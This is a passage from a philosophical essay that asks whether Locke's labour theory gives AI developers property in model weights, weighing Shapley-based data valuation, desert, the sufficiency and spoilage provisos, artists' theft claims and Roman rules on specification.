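Substitutes can also reduce the developer's share. If a second, equally capable developer is added to the case without free data, there are six orders of arrival, and the data are the decisive addition in four of them. The data get about 67 and each developer gets about 17. The second developer gets its 17 even though its work adds nothing once the first has trained the model.

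The arithmetic is sound. *AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing the value of AI-generated content, calls the Shapley value the gold standard for this kind of problem because it follows from axioms of fairness. For instance, the shares add up to the total, and parties who make the same difference get the same amount. But the Shapley value measures how much difference a party makes, which depends on who else could have taken its place. That may be a sensible basis for a contract, but it is a strange basis for a right that is supposed to come from labour, because a novelist's share could fall if somebody else later gave their book away, even though she had worked just as hard on hers.

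Varden argues that every Lockean theory needs an objective way to value resources and productive activity at a particular time in history, and that there isn't one. The price of oil was quite different before modern science, and today it depends partly on how much people choose to drive. Locke wanted a person's rights to depend on the law of nature and not on anybody's arbitrary will, but if people own things in proportion to the value of their work, what they own depends on what others feel like buying.

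Mossoff could reply that he means usefulness, not price. That avoids the oil example, but without prices as a common unit, it is hard to add one person's use of a thing to another's. It is also hard to say what counts as useful. Varden asks whether someone who lets tomatoes rot in order to photograph them has wasted the tomatoes or used them. A model that writes bad poetry for its owner's amusement raises the same question.

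Her objection seems right about shares, but it is less damaging when the difference in value is large. We don't need a unit of value to know that a model that answers questions is more useful than one that produces gibberish. Rough comparisons can show that training adds value, but we can't use them to divide that value between a developer and the people who wrote two billion documents.

### Paying the people behind the data

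Anyone who wants to pay data contributors has to choose how to measure their contributions anyway. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated some of the choices. A data dividend is a share of an AI system's profits, paid to the people whose data trained it. The governor of California had recently proposed one, and most people discussing the idea assumed that contributors would receive more if their data contributed more to the system.

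Vincent and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with several kinds of model. They estimated how much a model's error would change if each example were missing, and set the dividends accordingly. Some of the dividends were much more unequal than incomes in the United States. In many cases, the median dividend in one demographic group was less than 80% of the median in another. Data dividends could therefore increase inequality, though some people hoped they would reduce it. They also consider pooling the money and spending it on something like schools or roads, which would avoid valuing each person's data.

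Removing one example at a time can also leave people without credit when their examples overlap. If two people supplied the same fact, the model may do just as well when only one of their examples is removed, so neither person gets anything, although the model needed one of the two. Shapley's method would split the credit between them, but an exact calculation has to consider every combination of contributors. Each extra contributor doubles the number of combinations, so thirty contributors produce more than a billion.

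*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) presents a shortcut for search engines that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. It matched the accuracy of the best earlier methods with as little as a ninth of the resources. But the method is for paying the usually few sources of a particular answer, and does not deal with the far larger number of people behind a model's training data.

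*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes that the form of each musician's contract should depend on how accurately the platform can trace generated songs back to that musician's catalogue. The paper acknowledges that the choice of tracing technology will increasingly shape who gets paid. The proposal is practical, but two musicians who worked equally hard might get different contracts because one is easier to trace. *AME* criticises existing methods for concentrating on training data, and would divide the value among those who supply data, models and prompts, so the user who typed the request would also have a claim.

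All these schemes offer contributors money, but none offers anyone the power to forbid the use of the weights. Why should a developer's labour earn more than money?

### Deserving a reward without deserving the weights

Many people feel that someone who does useful work deserves a reward. Becker (1993), in *Deserving to Own Intellectual Property*, asks when that reward should be property. He starts from a challenge by the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who in effect asked why I should reward you with property for labour I never asked you to do.

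Becker answers that a person who benefits the public deserves a "fitting and proportional" benefit in return, provided that the work was permissible and the person was not already obliged to do it. A return is fitting if the person receiving it would regard it as good after considering all the options. It is proportional if the public does not sacrifice more to provide it than the worker sacrificed to do the work. In Becker's example, a middle-class adult gives a child a bicycle. The child benefits enormously but the adult sacrifices little, so the child does not owe the adult a luxury car.

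If that is right, what a developer deserves depends on what it gave up, not on how much the world gained from its model. Suppose it spent $500 million on training and has earned that back several times over. A permanent right to stop everyone else from using the weights might then deprive the public of far more than the developer gave up. The developer could reply that it took a large risk, and that the return on a successful model has to cover the failures. This is a fair reason for a larger return, but the return could still end.

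Becker concludes that desert clearly supports property only if a fully informed worker would accept no other return as fitting, and if granting property would not demand a disproportionate sacrifice from others. Otherwise, the public can reward the worker in other ways, such as by awarding medals and honours or naming an invention after its inventor. A model's developer could receive payments from users, a government prize, or an exclusive right for a few years. If it trained the model to make money, it can hardly claim that no amount of money would be a fitting return.

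Becker describes people who become so attached to what they have made that their sense of who they are depends on what happens to it. He thinks this can sometimes justify giving them property rights, if society encouraged the attachment. This might be true of a novelist who finds her life's work in a training set, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a company.

Proudhon's challenge is also stronger from some people than from others. A stranger who never uses a model can say that he asked for nothing and owes nothing. It is harder for somebody who copies the weights to say this, because he has chosen to benefit from the developer's work. But the developer chose to benefit from the novels in its training data in the same way, so it cannot dismiss the novelists by saying that it never asked them to write.

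Becker thinks that even where desert supports property, it cannot justify shutting out someone who deserves the same reward, such as an independent inventor of the same device. How much this matters depends on how we define the product. He distinguishes the fine structure of a work, such as the exact words of *Don Quixote*, from its coarse structure, such as the plot. A right over the exact numbers in a file would leave competitors free to build equally good models, while a right over everything the model can do would shut out companies that had done just as much work. Distillation is an intermediate case, because the rival has done work of its own but has not done it independently.

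The desert argument mainly lacks a reason to reward the developer with a right to exclude others rather than in some other way. Weights, unlike wheat, are non-rival, so we have to compare exclusion with other rewards, counting the loss to people who would otherwise have used the weights. The comparison might still favour exclusion, particularly if the right is limited, but the developer's hard work alone does not justify it.

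Owning one's labour, in the sense of being free to choose one's work, also doesn't determine how much one should get for it. Liberty Matters' *Locke and Labour* asks how a tax collector who took 25% of the value of people's labour would violate their right to control that labour, since they could still work how and with whom they wanted.

### Justifying property and identifying owners

*What counts as original appropriation?* (van der Vossen, 2009) offers a way round this gap by distinguishing between justifying property and identifying its owners. Critics of Locke expect an act such as labouring to do both, and then complain that no act could. Van der Vossen agrees that no act could, and argues that the justification has to come from what a general practice of property does for people, for example by encouraging them to use resources productively.

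In principle, almost any act could then identify the owner. If everybody understood that dancing around an object made it the dancer's, dancing could establish ownership. But some acts suit property's purpose better than others. If property exists to encourage production, it makes sense to give an unowned thing to whoever starts using it productively, because that person is already doing what the rule is meant to encourage. Van der Vossen calls this a "natural" act of appropriation, and thinks it is what Locke meant by labour. It would explain why picking up an acorn is enough, since the act only has to show whose acorn it is and does not have to justify property as well.

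Waldron's two worries don't affect this argument. Winning a race determines who gets the medal, even though the running isn't in the medal and a runner who loses her breath on the track gains no claim to the track. In the same way, the woman's digging can determine who gets the field without becoming part of it. Her right to exclude others comes from the practice.

Waldron also objects that one person should not be able to impose duties on everybody else by acting alone. Van der Vossen replies that people do this whenever they buy something. If I buy a chocolate bar, nobody else may buy it from the shop, even though nobody asked them. He thinks the duty needs a justification whether the owner bought the thing or was the first to take it, so the real question is whether there should be property at all.

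This seems to me the best of the arguments from value, but it makes the labourer's title depend entirely on the practice. If there is no good case for letting anyone exclude others from model weights, training a model can't give its developer that right, even if it makes the developer the best candidate for it. Van der Vossen says that his theory leaves room for new forms of property, including intellectual property, and mentions a court that recognised a salvage company's rights in sunken treasure it had reached only with remote cameras. But a theory can leave room for a new kind of property without showing that we should have it. He also accepts that property rights may come into question again when circumstances change, and he counts Locke's provisos among the conditions the practice itself imposes.

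In his 2021 essay, van der Vossen argues that ownership protects a person's work, which is something personal, and encourages people to do things that benefit society. The second point is the argument from incentives again, and it applies fairly well to developers. But exclusion also has drawbacks, and not only for the people it keeps out. If companies may not copy one another's weights, several will spend money and electricity training models that do much the same things. Exclusion may be worth these drawbacks for two years but not for twenty. The answer depends on incentives and prices, not on how hard the engineers worked.

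Even if the aim is to increase value, labour may not be the best way to identify the owner. In a reply published with van der Vossen's essay, Kogelmann borrows Nozick's example of a man who paints a piece of driftwood with pink enamel, which is labour but may make the wood worth less. Kogelmann admits that this is only one odd case. His more serious evidence comes from the economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill, who compared how early American settlers acquired land by buying it at auction, by having first refusal on land where they were already squatting, and by homesteading. Kogelmann argues that awarding property for labour has often destroyed value compared with establishing it in some other way.

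*Locke and Labour*, another reply, describes van der Vossen's view as a labour theory of property without labour-mixing, and doubts that it can ignore history. Suppose we gave almost all the land to one small family, chosen at random, and then let everyone trade freely. The market would reward people for what they contributed, but most of the family's contribution would not come from its own work. The essay concludes that if property is supposed to let people keep the fruits of their labour, it matters whether what they contribute is their own labour or something taken from others.

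The model a developer brings to market depends on its training data as well as the developer's own work. Rewarding only the last people to work on a model would encourage training, but it might discourage the writing, drawing and programming that training depends on. If the reason for letting developers own weights is that ownership encourages useful work, then the effect on this earlier work matters too.

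## If the training data were unowned, would the weights become private property?

Suppose a developer trains a model only on rainfall records, tables of chemical properties and novels long out of copyright. Nobody can complain that the developer used their property, so this is about as close as an AI company can come to Locke's settler on empty land. Suppose also that Waldron's objection has been answered and labour can sometimes create a title. The developer must still satisfy Locke's two provisos, and even then it may have a much weaker right than it wants.

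### Nobody's data and everybody's data

If a shell on a beach belongs to nobody, whoever picks it up need not justify taking it. But if everyone has a right to gather shells there, a person who takes them all must justify it to the others. The same distinction applies to data. *On water drinkers and magical springs* (Lambrecht, 2015) uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms for this kind of difference. People have a privilege to do something if they have no duty not to do it, and a claim-right if somebody else owes them a duty. If rainfall records are merely unowned, everyone has a privilege to use them, but nobody has a duty to leave them available. If mankind holds them in common, people also have some claim not to be shut out.

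Locke's sufficiency proviso makes most sense as an answer to people who already share a claim to the resource. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, notes that without Locke's theology it is less clear why the earth should start out common. Nozick treats it as unowned, and Simmons uses "common" and "unowned" interchangeably. Varden argues on secular grounds that if everyone has an equal right to preserve themselves, land must belong to everyone equally until someone appropriates it. That argument is weaker for data, since few people need something like a table of boiling points to survive.

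Data also differs from land in that people have to produce it. Damstedt (2003) points out in *Limiting Locke* that Locke's common contains undeveloped materials, while the public domain contains finished goods. Rain may be like the acorns in Locke's common, but someone had to measure it to produce a rainfall record, just as someone had to write *Pride and Prejudice*.

Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, denies that later users owe anything for this earlier work. If a thousand people freely give their ideas to mankind, they cannot demand payment from whoever later makes something valuable out of them. If they could, he argues, they would also owe compensation to anyone who wasted ten years on a false idea they had shared. This seems right about payment, but the public may want only to keep using what it could use before, and Moore's argument does not rule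 that out.

### What training takes from the common

Training leaves the rainfall records and the novels unchanged, whereas Locke's man drinking from the river removes some of the water. The developer claims only the new file of weights.

Hughes (1988), in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, argues that this makes Locke's theory easier to apply to ideas than to land. He thinks it can justify property in ideas if producing them takes labour, removing an idea does not significantly devalue the common, and nothing goes to waste. He reads "enough, and as good" as a guarantee of equal opportunity, under which each person can have as much as he is willing to work for. The developer easily meets this condition as far as the data are concerned.

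In Moore's version, creating something gives the creator a weak claim that others should not interfere with it. The claim becomes a right if nobody else is worse off than they were immediately before. Moore gives the example of a cook who invents a recipe for spicy noodles. Nobody else could use the recipe before it existed, so they lose nothing if the cook keeps it to himself. Nozick says much the same about patents, and the argument seems to apply equally well to weights.

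Lambrecht replies that Nozick confuses creating a thing with owning it. A thing that would not exist without its creator might well exist without the creator's right to exclude others. Some people create only if they will get that right. Others would create without it, and some of them give the result away, while the rest take the right if the law offers it. When someone who would have created anyway takes the right, everyone else loses the liberty to use a work they could otherwise have used.

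Developers probably include people of all these kinds. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells the model's answers could operate without any right against copying, at least until somebody leaked the file. Another might not risk hundreds of millions of dollars without that right. Since nobody can sort models by what their developers would have done, Lambrecht compares whole systems. His baseline is a world where people may freely use any published work they know of, and by that standard exclusive rights leave others with less.

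Moore would reject this baseline, but one of his own arguments supports it. He responds to Shelly Kagan's story of a king who saves a choking queen by pounding her on the back, and stabs her in the leg as he does so. Overall, she is better off than when she was choking. Moore answers that the rescue and the stabbing are separate acts, because the king could have done one without the other, and that the stabbing fails the proviso when judged alone. Training a model and stopping others from copying it are also separate acts, because a developer can do the first without the second. Training makes nobody worse off in the way the proviso forbids, but the developer's right would stop a stranger who already has a leaked copy from running the model.

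### Lost work, dependence and scarce chips

A model can harm people without using up any data, for example by taking customers from translators of old novels. Moore considers a similar case in which Fred and Ginger independently write almost the same computer program, and Fred has a distribution contract that lets him swamp the market. If Ginger's lost sales count as making her worse off, Fred's right fails, and so would a great many other rights. Moore replies that her chance of selling the program always came with the risk that someone would undercut her, and that the system of property may compensate her in other ways.

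That may not comfort the translators, but denying the developer ownership would not help them. If anyone could copy the weights, more companies would sell cheap translations and the translators would probably lose more work. Their complaint is against the use of the model rather than the developer's exclusive right to the weights.

The situation is different when people come to depend on a model. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, imagines that an inventor makes an enzyme that improves people's health, so someone adds it to the drinking water. Some people who drink it can then no longer digest ordinary food without the enzyme. If the inventor may stop others from making it, these people can starve even when they have plenty of food. Moore accepts that this would wrong them if someone had imposed the enzyme on them, but doubts that it would if they had knowingly taken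 the risk.

A hospital might similarly reorganise itself around a model and dismiss the staff who knew the old way of working. If the developer then withdraws the model and forbids anyone else to run it, the hospital is worse off than if the model had never existed. The hospital's patients had no say in its decision to rely on the model. A right that harmed nobody when training ended could therefore fail the proviso years later.

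Access to chips is another difficulty. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, observes that only a few firms have the resources to train the leading models, and says of such systems that "the inputs are collective; the infrastructure is private". A small company's freedom to train on the same rainfall records may then be of little use, because a few firms own the chips it would need.

Varden repeats an argument of Nozick's about scarcity and the proviso. If a newcomer finds nothing left to appropriate, the last person to appropriate something did not leave enough, so that taking was wrong. But then the person before had left nothing that the last one could rightfully take, so the earlier taking was wrong too, and so on back to the first. The argument does not apply to data, because every developer leaves all of it for others to use. It could apply to chips if they were part of the common,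 but people made and sold them, so a complaint about a shortage is a complaint about who owns the chips. The shortage still counts somewhat against exclusive rights in weights, because running a copied model takes far less computing than training another one.

### The enclosure of the scientific commons

Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, makes a more sweeping objection, comparing AI companies with the landowners who enclosed English farmland. A local lord owned the common land, but villagers could have rights to graze animals, grow food and collect firewood there. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners drove the enclosure of this land with hedges and ditches, and the villagers generally lost their rights. Many of them or their descendants went to work in factories. Williams admits that the villagers had been desperately poor, that historians dispute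 the economic gains and that some communities consented, but concludes that enclosure was theft.

On this account, the scientific literature is also a commons. Researchers largely choose their own projects, reviewers try to keep out bad work, and everyone can build on what gets published. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler calls this peer production, which is also how volunteers write free software and Wikipedia. Such a commons needs protection from defectors, who appropriate its wealth for private gain, and from incompetents, whose participation does more harm than good. Williams regards AI companies as defectors on an unequalled scale, whose products also encourage mass incompetence.

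The evidence for defection includes Kandpal and Raffel's estimate that paying for the training materials would be the largest cost of a major model. Williams infers that those materials are responsible for most of the model's value. This inference is hasty, because a text can be expensive to produce yet add little to a model. Hiring people to rewrite every recipe on the internet would be very expensive, but a model might do nearly as well without most of them.

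The evidence for incompetence is more worrying. Software volunteers receive large numbers of worthless contributions, Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, and researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. Editors and reviewers have to deal with all this, and some may give up. Williams grants that AI also gives something back, including important new mathematics, and considers comparing its makers to fertiliser companies. But Williams thinks the comparison is imperfect, because scholars mostly do not work for profit and the AI companies hope to make fortunes.

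Williams concedes that the companies bring new resources into use instead of seizing old ones, so that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched". Locke held roughly this limited view, since he had no objection to private gain from common things provided that enough remained for others. Anyone can still read the journals after a model is trained on them, whereas enclosure left villagers with nowhere to graze their cows. The charge that AI turns common wealth into private profit therefore needs some further principle, such as a duty to share the profits.

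The charge about junk fits the proviso better. A scientific literature needs people to add to it and check it, and if they stop, later researchers will have less to draw on, even if every old paper is still there. But the people who submit junk do this damage, with help from whoever supplies the model, and a developer that gave its weights away might make the problem worse. The damage is a good reason to regulate how people use models, or to make developers help pay for reviewing, but it does not show that nobody can own a model.

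Williams also describes a kind of commons that would affect ownership directly. The GNU General Public License lets people use and change a program on condition that any program derived from it carries the same licence. If old novels came with a similar condition, a developer that trained on them might have to leave its weights open. Old novels have no such condition, so anyone may film *Pride and Prejudice* without giving the film away. People who hold something in common could adopt one, but if a thing is unowned, there is no group to do so.

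### Models and data that nobody uses

A file of weights does not rot, but writers on intellectual property disagree about whether this makes the spoilage proviso irrelevant. Damstedt contrasts Hughes, who thinks intellectual property seldom involves waste, with the philosopher Edwin Hettinger, who finds waste almost everywhere in it.

Damstedt defines waste as failing to put a unit of a product to any use. A farmer with too many plums can sell them, and the money won't spoil. But whoever creates a non-rival thing has in effect produced an unlimited number of units, and cannot sell them all. Damstedt concludes that the creator loses the right to exclude people from the units that would go to waste. This gives the public what he calls a Lockean fair use right.

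Suppose a thousand people would pay $300 for a copy of some weights, and another nine thousand would pay only $20. The developer earns $300,000 by charging $300 and $200,000 by charging $20, so it charges $300. Nine thousand people go without copies that would have cost almost nothing to make. On Damstedt's view, the developer has no right to stop them from making their own. It could avoid the waste by charging each group a different price, but it seldom knows who belongs to which group. Those who would pay $300 also have good reason to pretend they would pay only $20.

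Copies that nobody ever made can count as waste on Locke's reasoning, odd as that sounds. He blamed the man who let his acorns rot because others could have eaten them, and others could have used the copies. A more serious difficulty is that the nine thousand could pass their copies on to the thousand, after which the developer would have nothing left to sell. Damstedt means to limit the property right, but because weights are so easy to copy, his limit might remove most of it.

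The proviso applies most clearly to a model that its developer has retired. If the file sits unused on a disk, every possible use is going to waste, and the developer has little ground to object if someone who already has a copy runs it, though it may still object to someone breaking in to get one. A model that the developer withholds because it could help people make weapons is different, since Locke's test is use "to any advantage of life" and keeping such a model idle may be more advantageous than running it.

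Hoarding data can also break Locke's provisos against waste and against leaving too little for others. A company that scans a million old books and does nothing with the scans wastes them, but it leaves enough for others, who can still scan the books in the libraries. If it buys the only surviving rainfall logbooks and locks them in a vault, it breaks both provisos. Locking the logbooks away is much more like fencing off a field than training a model is.

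### Whether Locke supports exclusive rights at all

Shiffrin thinks that Locke's theory does not support private rights in intellectual works. Peterson describes her reading of Locke as egalitarian. As Damstedt summarises her argument, she starts from God's command to make full use of the common, and concludes that people can do this with intangible things only if nobody owns them. A hungry man has to keep others from eating his acorn, but many people can use the same weights at once.

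If Shiffrin is right, the developer can satisfy both provisos and still have no exclusive right, because the provisos only limit a right that labour has already created. Moore objects that a society claiming to own knowledge must explain how it acquired that knowledge and why outsiders have no share. That is a fair question for a nation, but Locke's common belongs to all mankind, so it has no outsiders. Peterson has a better reply, that makers have rights in what they make, but a developer who relies on it must defend the maker's right as well as the provisos.

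Hettinger makes a related point without relying on Locke's theology. He asks why one person should have an exclusive right to something that everyone could use at once. Moore answers that many people could also use your medical records or a state secret at once, and nobody thinks this gives them a right to do so.

Moore's examples show that being non-rival is not a sufficient reason to make something free to all. But we protect medical records because they are private and state secrets because revealing them may be dangerous, regardless of who compiled them. Hettinger can accept both reasons, since he claims only that there is a case for sharing, which a good enough reason may defeat. The developer still has to give such a reason for not sharing the weights.

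### Possession, secrecy and copying

The case for letting the developer keep its own copy is strong. Even in Lambrecht's baseline world, an author controls her own manuscript, and a developer could likewise object if someone deleted its file or took its disk.

Secrecy is nearly as easy to defend. Moore imagines an inventor who works behind a cloak and lets people look only if they accept his terms. A developer that sells answers but hides its weights is in a similar position. Moore thinks the contract would have no force unless the inventor were already entitled to the invention, but that seems wrong. A guide who knows the way across a marsh can charge travellers to show them the path without owning it. Both the guide and the developer need only the liberty to keep quiet. But if the travellers drop a map and a stranger finds it, the guide has no right to keep the stranger out of the marsh.

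The developer needs a right against copying to stop a stranger from using a leaked copy, and that right is much harder to derive from Locke. Moore quotes a case from Waldron's *From Authors to Copiers* (1993), in which a man develops a cure for a fatal disease and withholds it from a dying patient whose politics he dislikes. Moore replies that failing to benefit someone is not harming him, just as Jones does not harm Smith by declining to take a punch for him. That is a reasonable answer if the patient is asking for a dose. But if the patient has come across the formula and can make the drug at home from his own materials, a right against copying would let the inventor stop him, which is interference rather than a failure to help.

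Moore would be content if labour and the proviso gave creators exclusive use, possession and management rather than full ownership, and he thinks creators can bargain for more. In the bargain he describes, society grants authors and inventors limited rights in return for disclosing work they might otherwise have hidden. A developer that published its weights could ask for those terms. One that sells its model's answers but keeps the weights secret has not given the public the disclosure that the bargain rewards.

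## If the data belonged to others, what does the developer's labour earn?

Most leading models are trained partly on recent books, photographs and drawings that belong to somebody, and Locke did not mean his labour argument to apply to things that already have owners. In section 27 he says that labour "excludes the common right of other Men", so it creates a title only while the thing is still common. In section 34 he adds that a newcomer who still has equally good land to improve "ought not to meddle with what was already improved by another's Labour".

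A newcomer who ploughs up a woman's wheat clearly meddles with her field, since he takes both her ground and her crop, but a developer that trains on a novel leaves the novel as it was. Locke objects that the newcomer wants the benefit of someone else's pains. The developer wants this too, since it would have no use for the novel if nobody had worked on it. But a farmer who sees that his neighbour gets more wheat by growing clover first, and does the same next year, also benefits from her pains, and nobody would say that he had meddled with her field.

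So a developer can't come to own a novel by training a model on it. Section 34 leaves open whether the training wrongs the novelist and who should have the weights.

### The stolen grain

In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Goetze (2024) argues that developers who train image generators on artists' pictures without permission steal the artists' labour. An open letter protesting this training called it "the greatest art heist in history", which Goetze says is literally false because no artist has lost a picture. Plagiarism does not quite fit either. People use generators to imitate living artists, including the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski, who says that interest in his commissioned work has dropped. But that harm comes from how some people use a finished model, and Goetze wants to know what is wrong with making one.

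Goetze finds a better description in a digital artist's deleted tweet. The artist wrote that bakers normally buy their wheat, but now people have built robots that fly to the farmer's field, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. Goetze supports this comparison with Locke's labour argument. Artists begin with things that nobody owns, such as ideas, techniques, old stories and works out of copyright. They own their labour and mix it with these things, so they own the resulting pictures. A developer that takes the pictures to build a model is like someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it. The thief did the baking, but he has no right to the cake because he had no right to the grain.

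Goetze argues that the developer wrongs the artists and does not own what it made from their work, but does not claim that the artists own the model. One widely used training set has nearly five billion captioned images, so an equal share of the model would be worth very little.

### Learning from other people's pictures

Artists also learn from one another's work, usually without asking. As students they copy the painters they admire, and they borrow poses and colours for the rest of their lives. Unless learning without permission is theft, which would make most art stolen, the developer seems to have stolen nothing.

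Goetze's main answer is that theft is wrong because it uses what belongs to other people without their consent, which treats them merely as means to one's own ends. On this view, a thief need not deprive anyone of anything. Artists share their pictures on the understanding that other artists will learn from them, so they already have each other's permission and seldom ask for it. That understanding did not cover collecting billions of pictures to train a model, and until recently most artists did not know that anyone was doing this. Goetze compares these artists to people who put personal details on Facebook for their friends to see and then discover that the company has been using those details to target advertisements.

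This explains the difference between a student and a scraper without any theory about creativity or minds. However, expectations change. An illustrator who posts a drawing today could certainly expect it to train a model, but could hardly have expected this in 2015. If permission depended only on what people expect, developers could make scraping permissible by doing it for long enough. Goetze therefore needs to say that permission also requires artists to accept the practice, and there is good evidence that many do not. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, mentions fan fiction writers who took their stories offline, and others who wrote explicit ones to spoil them as training data.

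Goetze also appeals to fairness. Pictures are non-rival, so the sufficiency proviso does not apply to them directly, but Goetze thinks that the concern behind it, for other people's shares, does. The philosopher John Rawls held that income, opportunity and other social goods should be equal unless an inequality benefits those who have least. Image generators take work away from illustrators, many of them already badly paid, and bring the profits to companies such as Google and Microsoft. A generator draws on its whole training set, while a human artist uses only a few references at a time, and it can produce pictures much faster. Goetze describes this as "suffocating the competition".

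That may well be unjust, but it is a different wrong from theft. A generator trained only on paintings from before 1850 might put the same illustrators out of work without using anything of theirs. Goetze grants that paying artists royalties would leave this injustice in place. It would presumably remain even if every artist had sold her pictures willingly and nothing had been stolen.

### Waldron's objection to the artists

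Goetze mentions Nozick's doubts about mixing labour with things but assumes that somebody can give a satisfactory account of it. Goetze's case for the artists depends on mixing, since it says that an artist owns a picture "because their creative labour is mixed with the resulting images". Waldron's two worries are that labour cannot be an ingredient and that supplying an ingredient need not entitle anyone to the whole mixture. Both therefore count against artists as much as against developers.

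Suppose an illustrator spends an evening drawing a dragon. When she finishes, the act of drawing is over, like the digging in the field, and what remains is an arrangement of ink.

To claim the weights, she would have to rely on mixing twice. Her labour would have to enter the picture, and then pass from the picture into the weights when somebody else trained on it. The example of the model with one weight showed that the second step is no easier than the first.

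Waldron's objection applies to both sides, though each may be tempted to use it only against the other. If a developer tells the illustrator that her labour cannot be in her picture, it cannot consistently claim that its engineers' labour is in the weights. The same inconsistency arises if the illustrator uses the objection against the developer while claiming that her own labour is in her picture.

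If ownership comes from making things, the artist who drew the dragon has a stronger claim than the developer. She chose every line and knew what she was making, whereas nobody at the company chose any of the weights. But a maker's right would give her the picture, not the model, which other people made later. The restated arguments from labour can support her complaint that somebody used her picture, but they do not give her title to the weights.

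### What contributors can still claim

Copyright does not depend on mixing labour, so Waldron's objection does not affect it. A legislature can give novelists a right over copies of their novels because it wants people to write novels, or because it thinks novelists deserve the income. Whether training infringes that right is a question for the courts. A contributor who relies on a statutory right also has to accept its limits, including its expiry date.

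Consent is more difficult. Artists can complain that nobody asked them only if developers had to ask. Someone opening a café, for example, does not need permission from the owner of the café across the road. If artists say that developers needed their consent because they owned their pictures, and that they owned their pictures because they had mixed their labour with something, their complaint fails along with the labour-mixing argument.

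Goetze has another example that avoids this problem, borrowed from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues. It is wrong to copy someone's notes in secret, even if good comes of it. Most people would agree without first asking whether the note-taker had mixed her labour with the lecture. The copier seems to do wrong by taking advantage of access that she gave for another purpose or did not give at all. The example therefore supports a contributor who kept her work behind a login or posted it with a notice against scraping. It gives less support to someone who posted work without conditions when the rule was unsettled. If the copier uses the notes to write an excellent essay, he may owe the note-taker an apology and perhaps some money, but she does not own the essay.

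Contributors can also object to unfair terms, for example when a developer that learned from them without asking forbids them to learn from its model. This objection doesn't depend on a theory of property. The developer could meet it by paying contributors, giving them cheap access to the model, or no longer complaining about distillation.

These demands can conflict. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) cites Goetze's argument as a moral basis for artists' claims, but warns against assuming that all artists want the same thing. One artist it quotes proposed a tax on people and companies that use art made by AI trained on artists' work. A tax could raise money for artists whose contributions nobody can trace, but it would not help an artist who does not want her pictures in the training set at any price.

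### Wine from another person's grapes

Lawyers have debated cases like that of Goetze's baker for some two thousand years. The rules on making a new thing from someone else's materials are called specification, and they belong to the law of accession in its broad sense. *Nova Species* (van der Merwe, 2004) describes how two schools of Roman jurists disagreed about them. If a man made wine from another man's grapes, the Sabinians gave the wine to the owner of the grapes, reasoning that nobody can make anything without materials. The Proculians gave it to the winemaker, reasoning that the wine had belonged to nobody before he made it. Philosophy may have influenced both schools. The Stoics thought that a thing's matter was its essence, while Aristotle's followers thought that its form was more important.

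In the sixth century the emperor Justinian adopted a compromise under which ownership depended on whether the product could be turned back into its original materials. A cup made from someone else's silver belonged to the owner of the silver, because it could be melted down, while wine made from someone else's grapes belonged to the winemaker, because it could not become grapes again. If the maker had supplied some of the materials himself, he owned the product in either case, because he had contributed materials as well as labour.

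Some later writers explained this rule as a reward for labour. Van der Merwe objects that the Romans had no general principle that people earn ownership by working on other people's goods. Dyeing wool, refining metal and repairing a damaged object all take skill, but none of them gave the worker title, because none produced a new thing. Some jurists thought that even threshing did not produce a new thing, because it only uncovers grain already in the ear. Van der Merwe prefers the legal historian Franz Wieacker's explanation that the rule reflected a practical difficulty. An owner who wanted his property back had to identify it, and he could not identify his grapes in a vat of wine.

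A Scottish case of 1999 shows how little labour may earn. A company sold one and a quarter million young salmon on credit, on terms that kept them its property until the buyer paid. The buyer fed and tended them until they were thirty times their original size, then went into receivership with more than £700,000 of the price unpaid. The buyer's lawyers relied on specification, the doctrine that someone who makes a new thing from another's materials can own it, and argued that the buyer had created the adult salmon. The judge, Lord Macfadyen, held that they were the same fish. In his view, specification covers only inanimate things whose materials are used up in making them. The buyer's work and the large increase in the salmon's value were not enough to make it their owner.

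Many countries have kept some version of these rules. Chang (2023), in *Specificatio*, finds one in about two-thirds of the legal systems compared. Most of those systems apply it only when the change is irreversible, and most give the whole product to either the maker or the owner of the materials. English textbooks say that the maker of a new thing gets it, although Waghorn, in *Specificatio's Raw Materials*, questions whether English law contains such a rule.

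### Did Locke have Roman law in mind?

Kotef suggests that Locke took the word "mix" from Roman law. If this is correct, Locke's language would be less eccentric. Kotef points out that Locke knew Grotius's criticism of the Roman rule that a common thing belongs to whoever first takes hold of it. Nocuń, in *Teoria własności Johna Locke'a a prawo rzymskie* ("John Locke's Theory of Property and Roman Law"), also connects Locke with the Roman lawyers. Would a Roman origin for the word answer Waldron's objection?

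Kotef's reading does little to answer Waldron's first worry, because it holds that the labourer's body mixes with the field, which a body cannot do.

The Roman rules explain why a maker sometimes gains the product, so they seem more useful against the second worry. But they give the winemaker his wine because it is a new thing, not because he put something of his own into it. If Locke borrowed his conclusion from these rules, the usual reason for it does not depend on what the maker added.

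Locke would also have been borrowing it for a different kind of dispute. The University of Glasgow School of Law's *Ownership of Embryos, and Mead, in Roman Law* (2023) explains that the mingling problems arose when the property of two people was joined, and discusses a proposal to treat frozen embryos the same way because each has two contributors. In Locke's story, as Kotef acknowledges, the labourer's opponent is the rest of mankind, who supplied the field in common. Ploughing a field also doesn't create a new thing, as making wine does. A Roman who sowed seed in another man's land lost it to the landowner, because the law treated it as part of the soil. Kotef's hypothesis may well explain why Locke chose the word, but it doesn't supply the premise that Waldron found missing.

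Roman law applies more naturally to training, which involves two parties, one of whom supplied the data. Before applying it, we need to know what happens when the maker took the materials without permission.

### Hoops and whisky

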